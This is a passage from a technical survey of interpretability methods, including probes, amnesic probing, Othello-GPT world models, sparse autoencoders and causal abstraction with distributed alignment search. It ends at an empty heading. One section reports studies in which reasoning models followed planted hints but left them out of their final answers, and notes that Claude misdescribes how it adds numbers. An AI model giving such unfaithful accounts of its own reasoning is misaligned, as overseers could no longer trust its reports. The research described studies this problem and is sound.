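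LIME can be applied to XOR at the input (1, 1), with a weight of 1 for that input, 1/3 for each input with one bit changed and 1/9 for (0, 0). Without the penalty, the best linear fit has a coefficient of −0.5 for both A and B. These coefficients correctly suggest that switching off either bit tends to raise the output. But LIME uses only the outputs for these inputs, so it gives the same coefficients for a lookup table, the OR/AND procedure and the two-case procedure.

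Even a surrogate that keeps most of the network's parts can go wrong. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. They simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer's attention head attends, keeping only the directions in which they varied most. With just four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions.

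Another simplification made each position attend only to the position with the highest attention score. It matched the original network closely except on brackets nested more deeply than in training, where it did slightly better than the original, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the network handles those inputs. The researchers suspect that the low-dimensional versions kept coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lost finer ones that the network needs for unfamiliar inputs.

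The gap also appeared in models that predict computer code, and it was largest for words that had occurred earlier in the same function. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java, the training language, and to as low as 61% for other languages.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used separating inputs to test whether transformers had learned the street map behind a set of taxi routes. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a series of directions, such as north or south-west. The researchers trained models on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

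All three models looked excellent on the usual tests. The next turn they ranked most likely was legal almost every time, and the shortest-path model found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

The researchers then applied two tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations. It measures precision, the share of the model's distinctions that are real, and recall, the share of real distinctions that the model makes.

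| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Detours also made the models less reliable. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. The random-walk model was much more robust, but its share of valid routes still fell to 51% when they replaced 75% of its turns. The map they reconstructed from the random-walk model's routes contained streets with impossible orientations, and they concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

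Vafa and colleagues say a model recovers the map if it produces exactly the sequences the map allows. Their results show that none of the three models recovers the map in this sense. But a model can contain an accurate map and still fail this test if it sometimes tracks its position on the map incorrectly.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) argue that this is what happened in the random-walk model. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited this internal position, the model usually chose a next move that suited the new position. They traced most of the illegal moves to interference. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one weakens, another can take over.

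In all 146 pairs of routes examined from the compression test, the activations correctly identified the intersection the two routes shared, although 94 of the pairs failed the test. Moving the destination farther away without changing the routes reduced the compression score from 0.983 to 0.167, so the score depended heavily on how difficult the rest of the journey was. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the benchmark's test pairs so that they would not require longer-range planning than the training routes.

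Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds up better for the two models trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same analysis to those models and could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in one and 17.1% in the other.

### Planets and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked what a network learns from new data. They reasoned that someone who understands Newton's laws can use them for problems other than predicting orbits. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted new positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

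They then tested it with what they call an inductive bias probe, which looks only at outputs. They retrained the network on 100 small artificial datasets and studied how it extended each one to new inputs. The answers in these datasets were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that relied on these quantities should give similar answers when their values are similar. The transformer often gave different answers for very similar states, and it often gave similar answers for states that were very different.

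In a further experiment, the researchers retrained the transformer to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives the force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers used a formula-searching program to find the law that best described the transformer's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different laws, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

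These results are strong evidence against the claim that the transformer had learned a general law it could apply to new tasks. They are weaker evidence about how it predicted orbits before the retraining, because a network might calculate something for one task and not reuse it for another.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the 2025 model's input format, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the model had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on continuous coordinates for single planets, adding noise to the earlier positions, and then tried to read physical quantities from the activations with linear formulas.

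The results depended on how many past positions the network could see. With two positions, the gravitational force was almost perfectly readable (R² of about 0.999), and the parameters of the orbit's ellipse were less so (about 0.9). With 100 positions, the ellipse was the more readable of the two (0.998, against 0.9 for the force). The paper calls the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian networks predicted orbits more accurately, so choosing the most accurate network would have meant choosing one that apparently relied less on forces.

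The evidence for these labels is limited, because a quantity can be readable from a network without affecting its output. Outputs on the training orbits also could not show whether the network continues the ellipse or calculates the force. Every orbit in this simulation is an exact ellipse around a fixed sun, so both methods give the same next position. A planet disturbed by another planet would be a better test, because its path is no longer an exact ellipse.

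### Asking the model

A language model can also describe how it reached an answer. Many recent models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the final answer. Such text is also output from the network, and it may be wrong about the process that produced the answer. For example, Claude describes the schoolbook method when asked how it added two numbers, although its internal circuits work differently.

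Researchers can check such accounts by planting a misleading hint in a question and seeing whether the model mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analyses the answers of 12 open-weight reasoning models to 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of these, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its final answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither, so a user who read only the final answers would have seen no mention of it in about two-thirds of the cases. The share of cases in which the model mentioned the hint only in its reasoning ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

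These figures come from keyword searches, which are a rough measure of faithfulness. They also count every answer that matched the hint, including mistakes the model might have made without it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a stricter design that first asks each question without a hint, then counts only the cases where the hint changes the answer. The paper also warns that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no influence, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

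Other experiments change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a serious mistake in one step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably did not depend on that step. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the model from different points in its reasoning to find where a hint takes effect. A hint might change how the model frames the question at the start, or it might slightly bias many later sentences without ever appearing in them.

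### Ruling out candidate rules

Behavioural tests are best at showing that a network does not implement a stated rule. If the rule is that every email address contains an @ sign, and the network accepts "25.net" as an email address, then the network does not implement the rule on all strings. No evidence about its internal workings can change that. The claim has to be weakened, for example by allowing some errors or covering fewer inputs.

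Several such tests together can rule out whole families of explanations. Friedman and colleagues' original bracket models were almost perfect on new bracket patterns, so they had not simply memorised the training patterns. Their accuracy fell to about 75% on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so they had not learned a rule that works at every depth. When they failed on shallower brackets, they often attended to a depth two levels too high or too low, which suggests that their method can confuse one odd depth with another, or one even depth with another.

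Vafa and colleagues narrowed the candidates in a similar way for models of the board game Othello. They retrained a model to draw the board after a series of moves. It often drew a wrong board that had exactly the same legal next moves as the real one. They suspected that the models group positions by which moves are legal, and tested this with the inductive bias probe. As they expected, models of several designs gave more similar answers for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both.

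This gave later researchers something specific to look for inside a network. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model's activations. For 91% of intersections, the activation pattern was closer to the average pattern for intersections with the same legal moves than to the average for any other group. But the model also had a distinct pattern for almost every intersection, so it had not reduced the map to a list of legal moves.

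## Decoding a rule's variables from activations

Probes are a standard way to look for a rule's variables inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the network's input from the network's activations. Researchers have used probes to predict a taxi's intersection or the force of gravity from a transformer's activations.

### Training a probe

Suppose a stated rule has an intermediate variable z, such as "A and B". A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activation vector h at one layer for each input, and labels each vector with the correct value of z. The researcher then fits a classifier to predict z from h, without changing the network's weights, and tests it on new inputs. If the classifier is a linear probe, it computes softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are the fitted parameters and softmax turns the scores Wh + b into probabilities.

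High accuracy shows that z can be recovered from the activations, but the probe may have done much of the computation itself. A probe with a hidden layer can compute XOR directly from the two input bits, while a linear probe can't, for the same reason that a single threshold unit can't. If a linear probe reads XOR from a hidden layer, the network must have transformed the input bits in a way that makes this possible. Even random weights can sometimes produce such a transformation, so researchers often run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

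### A variable with no effect

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a small network that adds three digits, i, j and k. It has three hidden units:

h₁ = i + j, h₂ = i + j + k, h₃ = k

output = 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃

Someone might claim that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. A probe would find both intermediate values, i + j and k, without error. But h₁ and h₃ have output weights of zero, like the spare unit in the earlier XOR network, so overwriting them would not change the output.

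The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property in "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" (2023). The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, so that the network behaves as if something false were true. Geiger, Harding and Icard connect requirements like these to a philosophical tradition in which what an internal state represents depends on both its causes and its effects.

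A probe alone tests only whether activations carry information about a variable. In the adding network, h₁ carries perfect information about i + j, but the network does not use it. A probe also cannot establish that a network misrepresents a property, because when the probe gives the wrong value, the error may be in the network's representation or in the probe's decoding.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses a control task to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using activations from the language model ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them word by word. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the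 real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe's accuracy on real labels is therefore weak evidence that ELMo had computed parts of speech. In another task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on the random ones.

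Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe labelled parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify from it.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random labels used in control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether success on random labels is due only to the probe.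 Activations that clearly identify each word make memorising easier, so a high control score partly reflects the network.

A control can also test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether copying a hidden state from a model's chain of thought into another run would lead to the right answer. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. Their AUC-ROC was higher by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

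These checks help establish that the information comes from the network, but they do not show whether the network uses it. Alignment maps need similar checks, because a complicated map can also perform computation that is then attributed to the network.

### Information the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks on a task in which a property could not help. The networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish the answers. The researchers then probed the networks for tense, using separate sentences in both tenses.

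Probes reached 82.8% accuracy on a network trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% on a similar network trained on the same number of ordinary examples. Guessing would score 50%. The results were much the same for whether subjects and objects were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. With random initial vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 63%, still above chance, both for the network that needed tense and for the one that didn't.

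Another experiment in the study used strings of a's and b's. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, which is XOR with the answers reversed. A random half of the strings also contained an inserted "c", which was unrelated to the right answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c" well above chance. It did worse on networks with smaller hidden layers, which suggests that networks with spare capacity are more likely to keep information the task doesn't require.

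### Removing a property

Amnesic probing looks for use directly, by removing a property from the activations and measuring the damage. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for the property and then removed the direction the probe relied on. For a single direction w, this replaces h with

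h′ = h − w(w·h)/(w·w).

Since w·h′ = 0, the probe now gives the same output for every input. A new probe may still decode the property from another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe did much better than always guessing the most common label.

Removing many directions could damage the model whatever they contain, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions. These are the results at BERT's last layer, where the original model identified about 94% of words correctly:

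| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

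Probes could detect the start of a phrase much better than guessing (59%), but removing this information did no harm. The model may have used it only in earlier layers. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions, which is good evidence that the last step depends on parts of speech or on something closely correlated with them.

The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions leaves just 30, which hold very little information of any kind. In the table's test, BERT could see the word it had to identify. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy fell to 4.67% whether they removed the directions that encode grammatical relations or random ones. By their own criterion, that result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

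Amnesic probing tests Harding's condition of use, at least for information that a linear probe can find. It deletes that information, so it doesn't test whether the model would treat a noun as a verb if the model's activations encoded the noun as a verb. Researchers have to change the encoded value to test that.

### The board inside an Othello model

In the game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves such as "C5", without a board or any rules.

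The model's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues trained another model without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. On games that did open with C5, which it could not have memorised, that model's preferred move was illegal only 0.02% of the time. Both models meet the behavioural standard with a small error rate, but these results don't show whether they work out the state of the board and then find the legal moves.

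Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time at every layer. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, compared with 26.2% for the same type of probe on an untrained network. So the trained model contained information about the board, though perhaps in a complicated form.

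They then adjusted the activations, starting at a middle layer, until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different state. They repeated this in the later layers, which might otherwise restore the old state. If the board with that square changed had N legal moves, they compared these with the model's N most likely moves and counted both wrong and missing ones. Judged against this new board, the model's moves averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06.

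This satisfies Harding's conditions of use and misrepresentation, because the model's moves fit the edited board rather than the one the game had produced. On the positions and edits tested, it also meets the algorithmic standard for a coarse procedure of working out the board and then finding the legal moves. It doesn't show how the model carries out either step.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the encoding was simpler than it had seemed. Their linear probes could tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") with 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white reached only about 75%. This is partly because a disc's colour is an XOR of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or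 "yours" and white is to move. A linear probe can't combine the two facts in this way, even if each is easy to read separately.

Editing the board also became simpler, because adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream changed a square's state. The model's moves had an average of 0.10 errors after a disc's owner was changed and 0.02 after a disc was erased.

Nanda and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism for empty squares. A square stops being empty once someone plays there, so the model only has to collect the moves so far to track which squares are empty. They used the weights alone to calculate what the first layer's attention heads write into the residual stream when they read a move. This output pointed almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862 (−1 is exactly opposite). This comes close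 to meeting the mechanistic standard for one small part of the rule.

The coarse procedure has limits, however. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model also has simpler methods for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors, so the model was still using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board was linearly readable even in a one-layer network, but only deeper networks used it for their predictions.

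### Many local rules

A person would update an Othello board with one general rule, following each line from the new disc and flipping the discs it traps. Later work found signs that Othello-GPT relies on many local shortcuts instead. One neuron implements the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule is often right, but the move to A4 might have trapped discs along another line and left row 4 unchanged. Other neurons would then have to correct the mistake.

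Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from the state of the board. In layer 5, which helps to choose legal moves, the trees predicted the activations of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well (R² above 0.7).

A tree that predicts a neuron's activation only describes the information the neuron carries, so Singh and colleagues also switched neurons off. For each square, they chose neurons whose trees responded to one line of discs that makes a move there legal. They compared positions where that line made the move legal with positions where a different line did. With the neurons off, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the first group and 7.9% of the second, excluding squares in the middle of the board. The neurons' effects therefore roughly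 match their trees, but the move usually kept at least a tenth of its probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

Researchers still disagree about how far local rules explain the model's representation of the board. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* reports mild evidence against the theory that individual neurons perform a "bag of heuristics", and proposes that attention layers copy each square's colour from earlier moves. Both accounts are compatible with the claim that the model keeps track of the board. But if the model computes the board mostly with local rules, it does not implement the general flipping rule.

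### Labelled features

A probe requires the researcher to choose a variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead finds directions first, and someone names them afterwards. It approximates each activation vector as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ,

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions, and training keeps most of the f's at zero on any one input. Each direction with its strength f is called a feature. A person or a language model reads the passages on which a feature is strongest and gives it a label, such as "legal language".

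The label describes what tends to be in the input when the feature is active so, like a probe result, it is evidence that the activations carry that information. In "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights and got features that scored about as well on automated tests of interpretability as those from trained models. A random network still passes on patterns in its input, so a feature can match one of these patterns even though the network has learned nothing.

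A feature's effect on the output can also differ from its label. In "SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features" (2025), Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov scored each feature separately on how well it captured patterns in the input and how clearly it affected the output. Few features scored highly on both. Steering the model's text worked two to three times better when they discarded features with little effect on the output.

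Features can still help find a mechanism. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used them to trace how Othello-GPT computed the state of a few squares after the eighth move of one game. Attention heads combined the earlier board with features for the latest changes. The paper limits its claims to the inputs it examined, and showing that the model follows a general rule would require tests on many more positions.

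## Interventions that compare a network with an algorithm

When researchers edited the board inside an Othello model, they compared the model's new moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The same kind of comparison works for any algorithm with intermediate steps. For example, the earlier claim was that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The first sum is 3 in a run on (1, 2, 3) and 9 in a run on (4, 5, 6). If the claim is true, copying the network's state for this sum from the second run into the first should change the output from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The adding network described earlier would still output 6, because its unit for the first sum had an output weight of zero.

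The example comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where Geiger and colleagues proposed a three-stage procedure. Researchers state an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, look for internal states that could represent the algorithm's variables, and test those candidates with interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers choose the algorithm before looking for its location in the network.

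### Causal models and abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction defines what it means for a network to pass every test of this kind. It treats the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. The algorithm's variables are its inputs, intermediate results and output, and the network's variables are its activations.

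An intervention changes one or more mechanisms. A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant, so the variable keeps that value whatever happens earlier in the run. Choosing an input is a hard intervention on the input variables. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that sets variables to the values they have in a run on another input.

Let L be the low-level model (the network) and H the high-level model (the algorithm). The condition in Geiger, Harding and Icard is that, for every intervention i in a chosen set,

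τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

- **Lᵢ** is the network after intervention i.
- **Run** gives the values of all the variables when a model runs to the end.
- **τ** (tau) is the alignment map, which translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm.
- **ω** (omega) translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm, so H_ω(i) is the algorithm after the matching intervention.

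One can intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms, or translate the intervention first and run the algorithm with it. The condition holds if both procedures always give the same result.

The set of interventions determines how much this condition requires. If the set contains only choices of input, and τ translates only inputs and outputs, the condition is the behavioural standard. If τ also translates intermediate states, those states must match the algorithm's variables in ordinary runs, but a perfect probe could also show that they do. The condition tests whether the network uses the variables only if the set includes interventions on intermediate states.

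In constructive abstraction, the simplest kind of abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a group of neurons. The groups cannot overlap, and some neurons may belong to no group. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues prove that every such alignment breaks down into three operations: leaving out some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating several values of a group as one value.

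### A hand-built equality network

Psychologists have long studied the task of judging whether two pairs match, as in the earlier example of shapes and faces. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, and some researchers have argued that it requires a symbolic architecture that neural networks lack. An obvious algorithm for the task uses two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first two items are the same and 0 if they differ, and B₂ is defined the same way for the other two items. The output C is 1 ("true") if B₁ = B₂ and 0 ("false") otherwise.

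Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small network that implements this algorithm. It has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, and two hidden layers. The function ReLU(n) returns n if n is positive and 0 otherwise. The first hidden layer computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, so their sum is the size of the difference between the first two items. Call this sum d₁, and call h₃ + h₄ d₂. The second hidden layer computes

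k₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), k₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), k₃ = d₁, k₄ = d₂,

and the output is

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

An output of 0 means "true", and a positive output means "false". If every input is a bit, there are four cases:

| First pair | Second pair | d₁ | d₂ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | false |
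| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | true |

The last two output weights have to be negative. With +0.99, y would be 1.98 in the last case, and the answer would wrongly be "false". For bits, weights of 0 would also work, but negative weights let the network handle other numbers. For example, on (0, 1, 0, 3), both pairs differ, but by different amounts. The sum k₁ + k₂ is 2, and subtracting 0.99 × 4 = 3.96 makes the result negative, so y is 0 and the answer is correctly "true". When both pairs differ, the network is wrong only if one difference is more than 199 times the other.

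Under the alignment map, B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. B₂ depends on h₃ and h₄ in the same way, and y = 0 corresponds to C = 1. In terms of the three operations, the map leaves out k₁ to k₄, merges h₁ with h₂ and h₃ with h₄, and treats the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the same value, "different".

An interchange intervention can now test the map. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 0, 0) as the source, and copy the first pair's units, h₁ and h₂, from the source into the base:

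| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | true |

The algorithm predicts this change. In the base run, B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. Copying B₁ = 0 from the source makes them equal, so C becomes 1. Without the copying, the network answers "false" on both inputs, so the new answer cannot come from repeating the source's answer.

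A map in which h₁ alone stands for B₁ fails the same test. Since h₁ is 0 in both runs, copying it changes nothing, and the network still outputs "false" where the algorithm would output "true". h₁ alone cannot represent B₁ because it is 0 both for (1, 1), where the items are the same, and for (0, 1), where they differ.

For bits, the four cases in the first table prove that every interchange intervention on B₁ and B₂ succeeds, because the second layer depends only on d₁ and d₂. The IIA is therefore exactly 100%. *Causal Abstraction* includes a larger version of the network that compares three shapes, each represented by a pair of random numbers. It has 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs, so an intervention on one variable has 6,561 combinations of base and source. If B₁ and B₂ come from two different sources, there are 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the alignment.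 A language model has far too many possible inputs to check them all, so researchers have to test a sample.

### Describing the activations differently

Researchers also started with constructive abstractions when they studied trained networks. In a 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues trained two networks to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A natural algorithm for this task compares the sentences phrase by phrase and combines the results in a tree. A network based on BERT got 88.5% of new examples right, and an older recurrent design got 46.3%. Interchange interventions showed a partial match to the tree in the BERT network and none in the recurrent network.

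A failed search for groups of neurons does not show that the algorithm is absent, however, because the network may spread each variable across neurons that also carry other variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network computes "x₁ and x₂" from two bits, using two hidden units:

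h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8, which is correct for all four inputs. The proposed algorithm stores the first bit in a variable V₁ and the second in V₂, then checks whether both are 1.

The natural mapping, in which h₁ stands for V₁ and h₂ for V₂, fails when the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Copying V₁ from the source makes both variables 1, so the algorithm outputs "true". Copying h₁ in the network sets it to 0.60, while h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false".

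But the hidden layer is only the input vector rotated by 20°. Undoing the rotation gives x₁ as the first coordinate and x₂ as the second. If the researcher copies the first coordinate from the source and then reapplies the rotation, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 1.28. Their sum is now 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The algorithm was right, but the researcher had earlier swapped the wrong quantities.

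Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation as abstraction-under-translation, relative to a set of allowed translations. The researcher first describes the activations in new variables, without losing any information, and then looks for a constructive abstraction among these variables. A rotation is a modest translation, because swapping a rotated coordinate changes the activations only along one direction. Other translations require much stranger interventions.

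Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the equality task with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair is the same, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Nothing in the circuit separately compares the second pair, but that pair is the same exactly when D₁ = D₂. The circuit's variables can therefore be translated into the algorithm's variables, B₁ and B₂, which record whether the first and second pairs are the same. To set B₁ to "same", a researcher has to fix D₁ at 1 and replace D₂'s mechanism with one that compares only the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to count even this as implementation, but they grant that many people would deny that the circuit really follows the algorithm.

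The earlier triviality argument suggests that allowing any translation would make implementation too easy to establish, so most researchers allow only linear ones such as rotations. This restriction can hide real structure. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that remember a sequence of symbols as vectors, with each vector's direction encoding the symbol and its order of magnitude encoding the position. Because the positions differ only in magnitude, no rotation can separate them.

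### Learning the rotation

In the two-unit example, the right rotation follows from the weights. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it. The method works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm, one of its variables and a layer of the network.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and multiply each activation vector by a rotation matrix R.
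3. Copy some of the rotated coordinates from the source into the base, undo the rotation and finish the run.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the matching intervention, and adjust R to reduce the error.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, then measure IIA.

If m is a vector with a 1 for every coordinate to copy and a 0 for every other coordinate, the new activation vector is

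h′ = R⁻¹[(1 − m) ∘ Rh_base + m ∘ Rh_source],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The copied coordinates make up a subspace, a set of directions within the space of activations. Training changes only R, so the network's own weights stay the same throughout.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a simple network until it solved the equality task perfectly. Using DAS, they then found an alignment with an IIA of 100% for the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Without a rotation, they could not find groups of neurons that represented B₁ and B₂.

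They also got 100% on a language task, in which the network had to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first word entails the second. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like this variable, but closer inspection showed that it consisted of separate representations of the two words. Copying both representations from another run also copies whatever relation holds between the words, so the intervention succeeds even if the network only computes that relation later.

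In the equality network, Geiger and colleagues could not divide the representations of "same" and "different" into representations of the individual items. This finding suggests more strongly than the score does that the network had already computed the relation at that layer.

### How Alpaca checks a price

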